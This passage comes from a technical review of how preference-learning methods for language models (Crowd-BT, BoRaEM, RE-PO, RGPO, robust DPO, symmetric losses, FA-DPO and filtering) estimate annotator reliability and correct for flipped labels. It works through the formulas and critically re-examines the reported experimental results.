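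The conditions are also far from practice, so the case for BoRaEM depends on its experimental results. Rewards must lie within 0.1 of zero, which keeps every choice probability between 45% and 55%. The number of comparisons must be a large multiple of the number of annotators times the number of items. In the largest dataset that Shejole and colleagues use, that product is 37 million, about 150 times the actual number of comparisons. Finally, the proof assumes that no annotator's own comparisons form a loop. An annotator can compare at most K − 1 distinct pairs among K items without forming one, so the last two conditions seem incompatible unless annotators label the same pairs many times.

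### How much the weighting gains

A rough calculation shows when to expect a benefit. For close pairs, the best weight for a label is proportional to the annotator's β. A developer who gives all labels equal weight needs more of them for the same accuracy, by a factor of

$$\frac{\text{average of } \beta^2}{(\text{average of } \beta)^2}$$

If half the annotators have β = 1 and half have β = 0.5, the factor is only 1.11. If five in nine are ideal and four in nine pick at random, it is 1.8. If those four in nine are adversaries, it is 81. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that modelling reliability gives more precise scores whenever annotators differ. The theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't show how many labels per annotator are needed before the extra parameters improve the scores.

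Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on FaceAge, in which 4,091 people made 250,249 judgements about which of two photographed faces was older. They measured success with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the fitted ranking puts every pair in the right order, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it is fully reversed. BoRaEM scored 0.5795 and plain Bradley–Terry 0.5754, a gain of 0.2 percentage points in the share of correctly ordered pairs. The dataset's creators had already removed people who failed test questions in which the two faces differed greatly in age, so few bad annotators were left to find.

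The gap widened when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who made up as many as 44% of all annotators. Some picked at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some gave deliberately reversed answers. BoRaEM and two similar methods held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley–Terry got much worse. The random and reversed annotators match β = 0 and β = −1, so the test favoured the heterogeneous model.

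On Passage, a smaller dataset of 11,763 judgements about which of two texts is harder to read, Crowd-BT came first:

| Method | FaceAge, tau | FaceAge, seconds | Passage, tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.5754 | 0.9 | 0.341 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.5787 | 138 | 0.378 |
| Heterogeneous model, gradient steps | 0.5793 | 83 | 0.369 |
| Heterogeneous model, BoRaEM | 0.5795 | 6.6 | 0.370 |

Fitting the heterogeneous model by ordinary gradient steps gave almost the same rankings as BoRaEM, whose main advantage is speed. The order of the heterogeneous model and Crowd-BT on Passage isn't settled. Xie and colleagues used a slightly larger version of the same data and got the reverse of the earlier order, with scores of 0.368 to 0.375 for three heterogeneous models and 0.354 for Crowd-BT. Plain Bradley–Terry scored 0.340, nearly the same as before. Modelling reliability clearly helped on this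 dataset, but the choice of reliability model mattered less than details of the fitting.

Estimating reliability can also make the rewards worse. In simulations by Shejole and colleagues with 100 items, 500 annotators and no adversaries, plain Bradley–Terry did better than BoRaEM and Crowd-BT when labels were scarce. The smallest datasets averaged four labels per annotator.

Aczel and colleagues found the largest practical benefit in a study that asked people to compare compressed images. They resampled the annotators 10,000 times and checked how often each method ranked the right compression model first. Among annotators who had passed a check of their eyesight and screen, plain Bradley–Terry was right 98.9% of the time and BBQ 99.9%. In the unscreened group, plain Bradley–Terry was right 24% of the time, Crowd-BT 32% and BBQ 61%. Kendall's tau hardly differed between the methods, so the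 gain was in separating the leading models, not in the overall ranking. Screening improved the accuracy of plain Bradley–Terry more than modelling reliability improved accuracy on the unscreened labels. Two of the three authors worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells such evaluations and paid for the study.

### Reliability in language-model training

Faces and texts recur in many comparisons, but a chatbot response usually appears in only one, so a network has to supply the rewards. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do this by building Crowd-BT's flip model into DPO and similar training methods. Let p be the probability that the language model in training gives to the recorded choice, and let η be the annotator's reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

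$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Training minimises $-[w\log p + (1-w)\log(1-p)]$, which treats w as a soft label. Each annotator's η is then set to the average w of their labels. In practice, this is a running average updated with every batch.

This limits the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability. Ordinary DPO pushes towards the recorded choice with a strength proportional to 1 − p, and RE-PO with a strength proportional to w − p. For η = 0.9, these are 0.5 and 0.4 when p = 0.5, and 0.95 and 0.27 when p = 0.05. Cao and colleagues write that a very low w reverses the direction of training, but by their own formulas that can't happen while η is above one half, because w is then always larger than p.

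Some of the labels with a low w are clearly wrong. In one example, the prompt asks for a single number that classifies a text about a film. The recorded winner gives the correct number and then adds many unrequested classifications, several of them wrong. The rejected response gives the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimates a 4% probability that this label is correct.

Cao and colleagues evaluated RE-PO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. On the main training data, RE-PO raised this win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and from 40.8% to 44.1% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. But these datasets don't identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming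 from one annotator. The result is therefore evidence for estimating an overall flip rate during training, but not for RE-PO's ability to tell annotators apart.

The gain also depends on the settings. A starting reliability of 0.9 gave the 35.5%, while 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave about 31%. Cao and colleagues used the best values for their main results, which they measured on the same benchmark as this comparison, so the seven-point gain is probably too high.

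MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators, which makes it a better test. On this dataset, RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate over ordinary DPO from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3. A run with one η shared by all annotators would show how much of the gain came from estimating η separately for each annotator.

Cao and colleagues also prove that each η converges to the annotator's true reliability if the language model's probabilities already match the true preferences, but a developer with such a model would hardly need the labels. In a more useful check, they flipped known fractions of labels at random, and the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, although random flips are exactly the kind of error the method assumes.

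Huang and colleagues estimate reliability before training instead. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), runs the three-way Dawid–Skene procedure on the labels, discards the comparisons it classes as ties, and trains on the rest. It also gives each comparison a weight that rises with the agreement among reliable annotators. The weighting is mild, since under their formula a unanimous comparison gets 0.88, a three-to-one vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.5.

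The baseline gave every annotator equal weight when combining the labels for each comparison. The table shows results for models trained on MultiPref. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, Qwen is a 7-billion-parameter model, and Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult prompts.

| Model and training method | AlpacaEval 2, baseline | With RGPO | Arena-Hard, baseline | With RGPO |
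|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen, DPO | 50.8% | 52.0% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, SimPO | 73.1% | 80.1% | 82.8% | 85.2% |

Most of the gains are small, given that a raw win rate on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. For Llama 3 with DPO, leaving out the reliability estimates lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result to 35.8%, while leaving out the weights lowered it only to 37.5%. So about 70% of the improvement came from the choice of labels.

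RGPO's advantage over the equal-weight baseline may have little to do with annotators, however. RGPO discarded 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, while the baseline discarded 12%, so the two models trained on different data. Dropping disputed comparisons could help even if every annotator were equally reliable. Huang and colleagues also tried filtering labels by how confident annotators said they were, and this did less well. But it removed only 4% of individual labels, whereas RGPO discarded an extra 17% of the comparisons. A closer test would drop as many comparisons as RGPO did, choosing them only by how the votes split.

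Huang and colleagues' second dataset, a release of HelpSteer2 with individual labels, doesn't record who gave which label. They treated the first label on every comparison as one person's, the second as another's, and so on down the list. RGPO improved most results there too. If different people filled the same position on different comparisons, those gains can't come from identifying reliable annotators.

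### Few labels, or no overlap

An annotator's reliability is hard to estimate from a handful of labels. Even if the true rewards were known, 20 labels on pairs whose rewards differ by 1 would estimate an ideal annotator's β with a standard error of about 0.5, half the distance between the ideal and random values. If the rewards differed by 3, the standard error would be 0.35. FaceAge averages 61 labels per annotator and Passage only 19. In MultiPref, Huang and colleagues found that the annotators with the lowest scores were mostly people who had labelled very little. Aczel and colleagues suggest that Crowd-BT did badly in their image study because most annotators made fewer than 40 comparisons.

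If an annotator has given only one label and it agrees with the current rewards, a larger β always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit, just as a reward gap does after a single vote. A prior prevents this. BoRaEM's prior pulls β towards zero, and in the example with three labels it would cut the new value from 0.77 to 0.43. A newcomer's labels therefore count for less than an average annotator's. Centring the prior on the average reliability would be fairer to people who have labelled little, but it would also give new spammers more influence.

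The Dawid–Skene method can't get any information about accuracy from a comparison that only one person labelled. If the two responses are equally likely to be the better one, an annotator who is right with probability a picks response A with probability ½a + ½(1 − a), which is one half whatever a is. Two annotators per comparison give one agreement rate for each pair of people, but the same rate could come from a perfect annotator and a poor one or from two middling ones. To estimate each person's accuracy separately, a developer needs at least three annotators, with every two of them having labelled some of the same comparisons.

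Crowd-BT and BoRaEM can estimate annotator reliability even when no pair is labeled twice, as long as the same items appear in many different pairs. Each face in FaceAge appears in about 55 comparisons, so an annotator's labels can be checked against rewards estimated mostly from other annotators' labels. In a chatbot dataset where each pair has one label and no two pairs share a response, a model that gives each response its own reward can fit every label, so every annotator appears perfectly reliable.

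RE-PO can estimate reliability even when annotators label different questions, because it checks each label against a network trained on similar responses. This works poorly for specialists. If one annotator labels all the legal questions, the estimated reliability will be high if the network fits that person's labels and low if it applies patterns from other topics. Either way, the estimate doesn't show whether the legal judgements are sound. Developers can avoid the problem by giving every annotator some questions in common, including easy ones, before dividing up the rest.

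### When the outvoted annotator is right

All these methods measure agreement, either with other annotators or with a model trained on their labels. Suppose X, Y and Z label 100 comparisons, and in 30 of them the more fluent response contains a factual error. X always notices the error, Y and Z never do, and all three agree on the other 70 comparisons. Y and Z then agree with each other on all 100 and with X on 70. The formula for three annotators gives Y and Z an accuracy of 100% and X an accuracy of 70%. More comparisons of the same kind would not change these estimates, because the formula assumes that annotators make errors independently, and Y and Z make the same errors.

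Annotators with a minority taste also get a low reliability, for example someone who consistently prefers short answers when most annotators like long ones. In BBQ, their labels at worst have no weight. In the heterogeneous model, β can become negative, and each vote for a short answer then counts as evidence for the long one.

RE-PO judges annotators partly by whether their labels agree with the language model being trained. Cao and colleagues start from models that already have preferences from earlier training, and they acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to trust the wrong labels. On MultiPref, most annotators ended up with an estimated reliability (η) close to 1, while a minority scored much lower under every starting value they tried. Cao and colleagues describe this minority as noisy because their labels conflicted with the model's predictions, but careful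 annotators with different standards would produce the same conflict. MultiPref records which annotators are experts, so one could check whether experts are over-represented among the low scorers.

RGPO changes the weight given to different questions as well as different annotators. Among Huang and colleagues' examples, a question about what a Sierpinski triangle is has high agreement, and one about good ways to keep food warm has low agreement. Reducing the weight of disputed comparisons shifts training towards questions with a clear answer and away from advice and creative writing, where developers depend most on human preferences.

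Developers can often tell a careless annotator from one who applies a different standard. One way is to repeat questions, because people who pick at random contradict themselves, while people with an unusual standard don't. Another is to check whether the annotators with low scores agree with one another. Two people who are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors should agree on only 52% of comparisons. If they agree on 80%, they probably share a standard, and the developer should find out what it is before giving their labels less weight.

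## Correcting for wrong labels when annotators are unknown

Most released preference datasets don't record who gave which label, so developers can't estimate each annotator's reliability. Instead, they usually assume that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, and account for this flip rate when fitting the model.

### What flipped labels do to the reward gaps

As in Crowd-BT, but with one flip rate for everyone, the recorded labels favour the better of two responses with a true gap of d with probability

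$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-d) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d)$$

An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit does not account for flipped labels, so its estimated gap converges to $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ as the number of labels on the pair grows. The table shows the result for ε = 0.2.

| True gap | Careful labels for the better response | Recorded labels for the better response | Fitted gap |
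|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 79.9% | 1.38 |

At most 80% of the recorded labels favour the better response, however large the true gap is, so no fitted gap can exceed log 4, or about 1.39.

Small reward gaps shrink to about 60% of their true size and large ones to much less, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant can't correct the fit. The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If A's true reward is 3 above B's and B's is 3 above C's, then A's is 6 above C's, but the labels imply gaps of 1.22, 1.22 and 1.38. No set of rewards matches all three, so the fit is a compromise that depends on which pairs got the most labels.

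Given enough labels, random flips alone don't make a worse response look better, because q stays above one half whenever d is positive and ε is below one half.

One could fit the rewards as usual and then undo the shrinkage. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, give the formula. With g for the fitted gap and a = ε/(1 − ε), the true gap is

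$$d = \log\frac{e^{g}-a}{1-a\,e^{g}}$$

For ε = 0.2, this formula turns a fitted gap of 0.57 back into 1 and 1.22 back into 3. But it is very sensitive near the ceiling. A fitted gap of 1.32 becomes 4, and one of 1.40 has no solution. The formula also needs a pair of responses, whereas training a chatbot by reinforcement learning needs a reward for each new response on its own. Developers therefore use corrections that change the loss.

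### Building the flip rate into the likelihood

The most direct correction replaces the Bradley–Terry probability with q. If the recorded winner leads by a fitted gap of d, the loss becomes

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-d)\big]$$

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues modeled 10% of answers as random, which corresponds to ε = 0.05 because half of random answers happen to be right. If the assumed ε is correct, unlimited labels lead to the true gaps d, because the formula matches the observed share of votes only at those values.

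This mixture loss limits the influence of labels that contradict a wide gap, as does RE-PO, which applies the same flip model to each annotator. The mixture loss never exceeds −log ε (1.6 for ε = 0.2), whereas the logistic loss has no upper limit.

Wang and colleagues propose an "unbiased" loss for reward models and another for DPO, both of the form

$$-\log\frac{e^{d}+a}{e^{d}+1}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^d+1$ gives σ(d) + aσ(−d), which is q divided by 1 − ε. So this loss equals the mixture loss plus the constant log(1 − ε), which doesn't affect training. The 2026 losses are the 2017 correction in a different notation, except that Wang and colleagues tune ε for each dataset. They also offer a version multiplied by a constant so that the gradient with respect to d has a maximum size of 1. For ε = 0.2, the constant is 3, which has much the same effect as a higher learning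 rate.

### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Label smoothing uses a weighted average of the loss for the recorded label and the loss for its opposite. Write L(w, l) for the logistic loss when w is the recorded winner and l the recorded loser:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)+\varepsilon\,L(l,w)$$

Eric Mitchell proposed label smoothing for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the mixture loss. It is a poor substitute for the mixture loss, though, because it treats each recorded label as a soft label of 1 − ε. When a fraction ε of the labels is already wrong, this amounts to applying the same random flips again. With ε = 0.2, a true gap of 1 is learned as 0.34, compared with 0.57 without smoothing, and a gap of 3 as 0.68, compared with 1.22. The largest gap that can be learned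 drops from 1.39 to 0.75.

Smoothing is useful for limiting overconfidence, much like a penalty on large rewards, but it does not correct for wrong labels. It gives a pair with a single label a finite gap of log 4, or 1.39, and pushes any wider gap back towards that value.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss whose average over the flips equals the loss on clean labels. Their robust DPO subtracts the loss for the opposite label where smoothing adds it:

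$$\hat L(w,l)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)-\varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To check this, suppose that a careful annotator would have preferred w. The label comes out as (w, l) with probability 1 − ε and as (l, w) with probability ε, so the average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\hat L(w,l)+\varepsilon\hat L(l,w)=\frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big]L(w,l)+\big[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big]L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

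$$=\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)}{1-2\varepsilon}=L(w,l)$$

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject both the mixture loss and smoothing because neither equals the clean loss on average. This is a fair objection to smoothing, which leads to the wrong gaps. It is a weaker objection to the mixture loss, whose average still has its minimum at the true gap.

Papers sometimes omit the minus sign from the robust DPO formula. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prints the smoothing formula under the name robust DPO and attributes it to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. The paper's theorem comparing its own method with robust DPO is therefore about smoothing, and its benchmark results for robust DPO may be too. The robust DPO formula differs from the smoothing formula in having the minus sign and the denominator 1 − 2ε.

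The table shows how strongly one label pushes the rewards under each loss when ε = 0.2. A negative number means the push goes against the label.

| Loss | Label contradicts a gap of 3 | Fitted gap is 0 | Label confirms a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Mixture | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Label smoothing | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Robust DPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

A wrong label produces a larger gradient under robust DPO than under the ordinary loss. The method works only because right labels, which are more common, also produce larger gradients. Since L(l, w) − L(w, l) = d, the robust loss equals the logistic loss minus $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}d$, and this subtracted term rewards each unit of the gap d by the same amount. For a pair with one label, the robust loss therefore falls to minus infinity as the gap grows, and the size of its gradient with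 respect to d never drops below 1/3 for ε = 0.2. The mixture loss also lets the gap grow without limit, but its gradient shrinks to zero.

### The price in variance

An unbiased loss can still be very noisy. Take a pair with a gap of 3 and ε = 0.2. The clean loss is 0.05. Robust DPO assigns a loss of −0.95 if the label is right and 4.05 if it is wrong, and only the average over many labels is 0.05. In general, the variance that the flips add is

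$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,d^2$$

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that without the denominator, the variance stays bounded even as ε approaches one half. This helps little, because removing the denominator also multiplies the signal by 1 − 2ε.

They also prove a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one. The bound assumes that the flip rate ε is known, that the model's log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, and that the training responses vary in all of those features. Robust DPO needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many preference pairs to reach the same guarantee as with clean labels. That is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

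No other loss function can avoid this problem. For responses of equal quality, flipped labels reduce the information in the dataset by exactly the same factor, whichever method is used. The reduction is greater when the quality gap is wide. At a gap of 3 and a flip rate of 20%, one clean label is worth about 11 noisy ones, because the rare careful votes for the worse response, which show how wide the gap is, are hard to distinguish from errors.

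Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and trained on 10,000 pairs. DPO reached an average reward of 0.99 on clean labels. With the flipped labels, the average was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for smoothing and 0.99 for robust DPO. When they trained a reward model and then used PPO, the average was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss.

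This test favoured the method because it had one easily recognised quality, clear winners and exactly the kind of error the method assumes. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true flip rate is unknown, the gains were smaller. With a Llama 2 model, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, ordinary DPO by 46% and smoothing by 39%. The researchers tried four values of ε for robust DPO, found that 0.1 worked best, and used it for smoothing without separate tuning.

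### Losses that need no flip rate

A symmetric loss is one for which ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) always equals the same constant K. An example is the sigmoid loss, $\ell(d) = 1/(1+e^{d})$, for which K is 1. When a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, the average loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-d)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(d)+\varepsilon K$$

Label flips only rescale a symmetric loss and add a constant, so its minimum does not move for any flip rate ε below one half. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train language models without choosing a flip rate.

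In exchange, the fit loses the sizes of the gaps. If 64% of the labels on a pair favour A, the average sigmoid loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, just as it would if 99% did. With unlimited labels, the fit therefore gets the order right but treats a slight preference like an overwhelming one. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough for the trained model to earn more reward than the starting model, which is a modest guarantee. Training weighs reward against drift from the starting model, so exaggerated gaps between nearly tied responses can still make the model change more than it should.

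They also argue that one-sided errors do no extra harm, because swapping two responses reverses the label and turns errors in one direction into errors in the other. This is true for an annotator who favours the first position, if the order is random, but not for their own example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. That annotator's errors depend on which model wrote the better answer, and swapping positions doesn't change that.

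In a first experiment, networks learned to predict which of two handwritten digits was larger from 10,000 pairs with Bradley–Terry labels. With no labels flipped, the logistic loss reached 90% accuracy and the sigmoid loss 91%. With 20% of the labels flipped, they reached 74% and 86% respectively, and with 40% flipped, 58% and 69%. The networks went through the data a hundred times, so those trained with the logistic loss had ample opportunity to memorise wrong labels.

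The differences were smaller when Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for one pass over 20,000 preference pairs. On the UltraFeedback dataset with no labels flipped, the win rate against reference responses was 60.3% for DPO and 63.3% for the sigmoid loss. With 40% of the labels flipped, the win rates were 55.5% and 60.7%. So more than half of the sigmoid loss's advantage at 40% flipped was already there with no labels flipped.

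Robust DPO reached only 55.2% in the same test even with the true flip rate, in sharp contrast to the film reviews. The variance may explain this, since at a flip rate of 40%, 20,000 labels carry about as much information as 800 clean ones.

### Flip rates that depend on the comparison

Annotators probably make more mistakes comparing two long technical answers than two short jokes. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the flip rate ε vary between comparisons. Its method, FA-DPO, uses the mixture loss but predicts each pair's flip rate by logistic regression. The regression's inputs are the average and the difference, across the two responses, of length, probability under the language model, and current reward. Training fits the regression first, then alternates between updating the regression and updating the language model.

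Two explanations can now fit the same data. If 73% of the labels on a certain kind of pair favour one response, the true gap could be 1 with no flips or 2 with a flip rate of 20%. More labels of that kind can't distinguish these two cases. The method can tell them apart only because it assumes a simple model of flips, and its answer is right only if real errors follow that model.

Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO finds the right preferences given the right flip rates, and the right flip rates given the right preferences, but neither proof covers starting with both unknown. The predicted flip rate can also exceed one half, in which case training pushes the model against the recorded label. They present this as self-correction, but it could equally reverse a correct label on an unusual pair.

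To create errors for their experiments, they built a random flip model from the same kinds of features and reversed every label whose predicted flip rate exceeded 0.8. They adjusted the model to reverse the desired share of labels. For a given flip model, the features of a pair fully determined whether its label was wrong. To make the task harder, they let FA-DPO see only the lengths.

In tests with Pythia-1B, a small language model trained on UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels lowered FA-DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs from 73% to 71%. DPO's accuracy fell from 68% to 52%, and robust DPO's from 70% to 48%. Random flips at that rate would destroy most of the information in the labels, so FA-DPO could lose so little accuracy only because these flips were predictable. The experiment shows that FA-DPO can find a pattern in the errors when there is one of roughly the form the method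 assumes.

The results without added flips are more relevant to real data. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method, but its win rate was 66.9%, about the same as DPO's 67.0%. On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with larger differences between the responses, its win rate was 88.7%, compared with 87.0% for DPO.

### Choosing the flip rate, and choosing it wrongly

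An incorrect ε does different damage depending on its direction. Suppose the true flip rate is 20%. With unlimited labels on a pair, both the mixture loss and robust DPO lead to the following gaps:

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap if the true gap is 1 | Fitted gap if the true gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 1.65 |
| 20% | 1 | 3 |
| 25% | 1.25 | no finite value |
| 30% | 1.71 | no finite value |

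Assuming too low an error rate corrects only part of the shrinkage in the fitted gaps between responses, but is still better than no correction. If the assumed rate is too high, the gaps are exaggerated, and a fitted gap grows without limit when the share of labels favouring the better response exceeds what that rate allows.

Wang and colleagues claim that overstating the flip rate ε is harmless with their loss. Their proof assumes that a careful annotator would choose the better response every time, which makes the correct gap infinite, so the fit can't overshoot it. With choice noise, the correct gap is finite, and overstating ε can make the fitted gap too large. The order of the responses is still preserved, which may be why the rescaled version of their loss did well in their tests when ε was set high.

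Developers should therefore be careful with the common claim, repeated by Wang and colleagues, that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites the same range alongside agreement rates of 60–70% between annotators, but those agreement rates also reflect choice noise. For Anthropic's data, counting every disagreement as an error gave a flip rate of about 25%, but Ray Chowdhury and colleagues got their best results with a rate of 10%.

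They chose that value by accuracy on test labels, as developers often do. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so it doesn't measure whether the gaps between them are the right size. The share of contradicting labels on very easy comparisons is a better guide for choosing the value.

Error rates can be estimated directly on tasks where each response is either right or wrong, such as mathematics and programming problems. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) trained models on such problems, estimated how often a reward model wrongly accepted or rejected a response, and corrected the rewards accordingly. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming. Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that can be checked this way.

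### How much flipped labels cost a trained model

An often-cited estimate from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), as reported by Xu and colleagues, is that raising the share of flipped labels by 10 percentage points can lower the win rate by 30 percentage points. More recent measurements show smaller drops, at least for random flips.

Wang and colleagues trained two models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion, on Anthropic's dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model. The table gives win rates averaged over the four combinations of model and dataset. IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared loss and no flip rate. Dr.DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), uses distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against training data that differ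 from the true distribution.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| Label smoothing | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| IPO | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.9% |
| Robust DPO | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 84.5% | 82.6% | 75.8% |
| Mixture loss (Wang and colleagues) | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

DPO lost 7 percentage points when 20% of the labels were flipped and 17 when 40% were flipped, or about 4 points for every 10% of labels. Ordinary reward models lost 4 and 15 points, respectively. In Nishimori and colleagues' experiments, DPO lost only 5 points with 40% of the labels flipped.

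With the mixture loss, flipping 20% of the labels lowered performance by just over 1 point, as one would hope from a correction. Smoothing didn't help at all, as expected from its effect on the gaps.

But the mixture loss was already 10 points ahead of DPO before anyone added flips. The original labels contain errors too, so some of this lead may come from correcting them. Errors could explain the whole lead only if the original ones did more harm than an extra 20% of random flips. IPO gained 5 points without modelling errors. It seems likely that DPO was overconfident in this setup and that any loss that limits overconfidence would have helped. In that case, a developer might get part of the benefit by tuning DPO better.

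Errors that follow a pattern can be far more harmful than random ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on HH_Golden, where flips depended on features of the pair, flipping 10% of labels cut DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, the same share lowered it only from 67% to 60%, so the harm from a given share of wrong labels varies between datasets.

### Removing or down-weighting suspect pairs

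Developers can remove labels that look wrong instead of changing the loss. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model repeatedly on Anthropic's data and recorded its loss on each pair. The loss stayed low for most pairs. It stayed high for others, which suggests a wrong label, and fluctuated for a third group, often because people would find the two responses hard to tell apart. A reward model trained only on the half of the data with the most consistent labels produced a better chatbot than one trained on all of it.

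A model that selects its own training data tends to reinforce its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore train two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model picks the pairs whose labels it scores as most plausible, and the other model trains on them. Each model drops a share of pairs equal to the estimated flip rate. The table shows accuracy averaged over five tests for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

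| Labels flipped | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Robust DPO's loss | Filtering with two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 74.1% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% |

Filtering did best at every noise level, although the researchers were testing their own method and it requires training two models. With 40% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset flipped, filtering raised accuracy from 64% to 74% on RewardBench, but only from 60% to 61% on test pairs from Anthropic's dataset. RewardBench consists mostly of clear-cut pairs, which a filter like this also tends to keep.

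A filter can remove honest votes for the less popular response. With a flip rate of 20%, about 83% of the labels that contradict a true gap of 3 are errors. At a gap of 1, only 40% are errors, and the other 60% are ordinary choice noise. Dropping all of them would make a mild preference look unanimous, so filtering is safest on pairs with a wide gap. The mixture loss removes no labels, but it similarly discounts contradicting labels more when the gap is wide, reducing their gradient by 87% at a gap of 3 and by 55% at a gap of 1.

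Sun and colleagues instead reduce the influence of close pairs. Their method sets a larger target gap for pairs that the model already separates clearly and a smaller one for pairs that it doesn't. In their example of an ambiguous pair, one response to a question about work stress suggests hiking at weekends and the other suggests stretching during breaks. They report an average gain of 4.4% over other methods. But a close pair can still be labelled correctly, and a method that down-weights such pairs learns less about the preferences that are hardest to infer. Their experiments also can't show how well the method handles human error, because a reward model chose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt.

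### Why random flips are an easy test

Nearly all of these experiments add errors to existing data, and most add them at random. Cao and colleagues list inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and low-effort or adversarial feedback as causes of real errors. Most of these would affect some comparisons more than others. The test data are also often unusually clean. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues removed close pairs before flipping labels, and so did Xu and colleagues on UltraFeedback.

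Errors that depend on the comparison are not always worse. Nishimori and colleagues expect more of them when two responses are similar, where confusing the two does little harm. Assuming a constant flip rate can then cause harm. If annotators make no errors at a gap of 3, but the developer assumes a flip rate of 20% everywhere, the correction pushes the estimated gap to infinity.

Label errors are harmful when they consistently favour one kind of response. Suppose the shorter response is better in 30% of comparisons, and annotators who skim get two thirds of the labels on those comparisons wrong but make no other mistakes, so the overall flip rate is 20%. When a short response is better by a true gap of 3, only 35% of the recorded labels favour it. An ordinary fit then puts it behind by 0.6. Correcting with the right average flip rate puts it behind by 1.1, because the correction assumes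 that the majority label is right and widens the gap in that direction.

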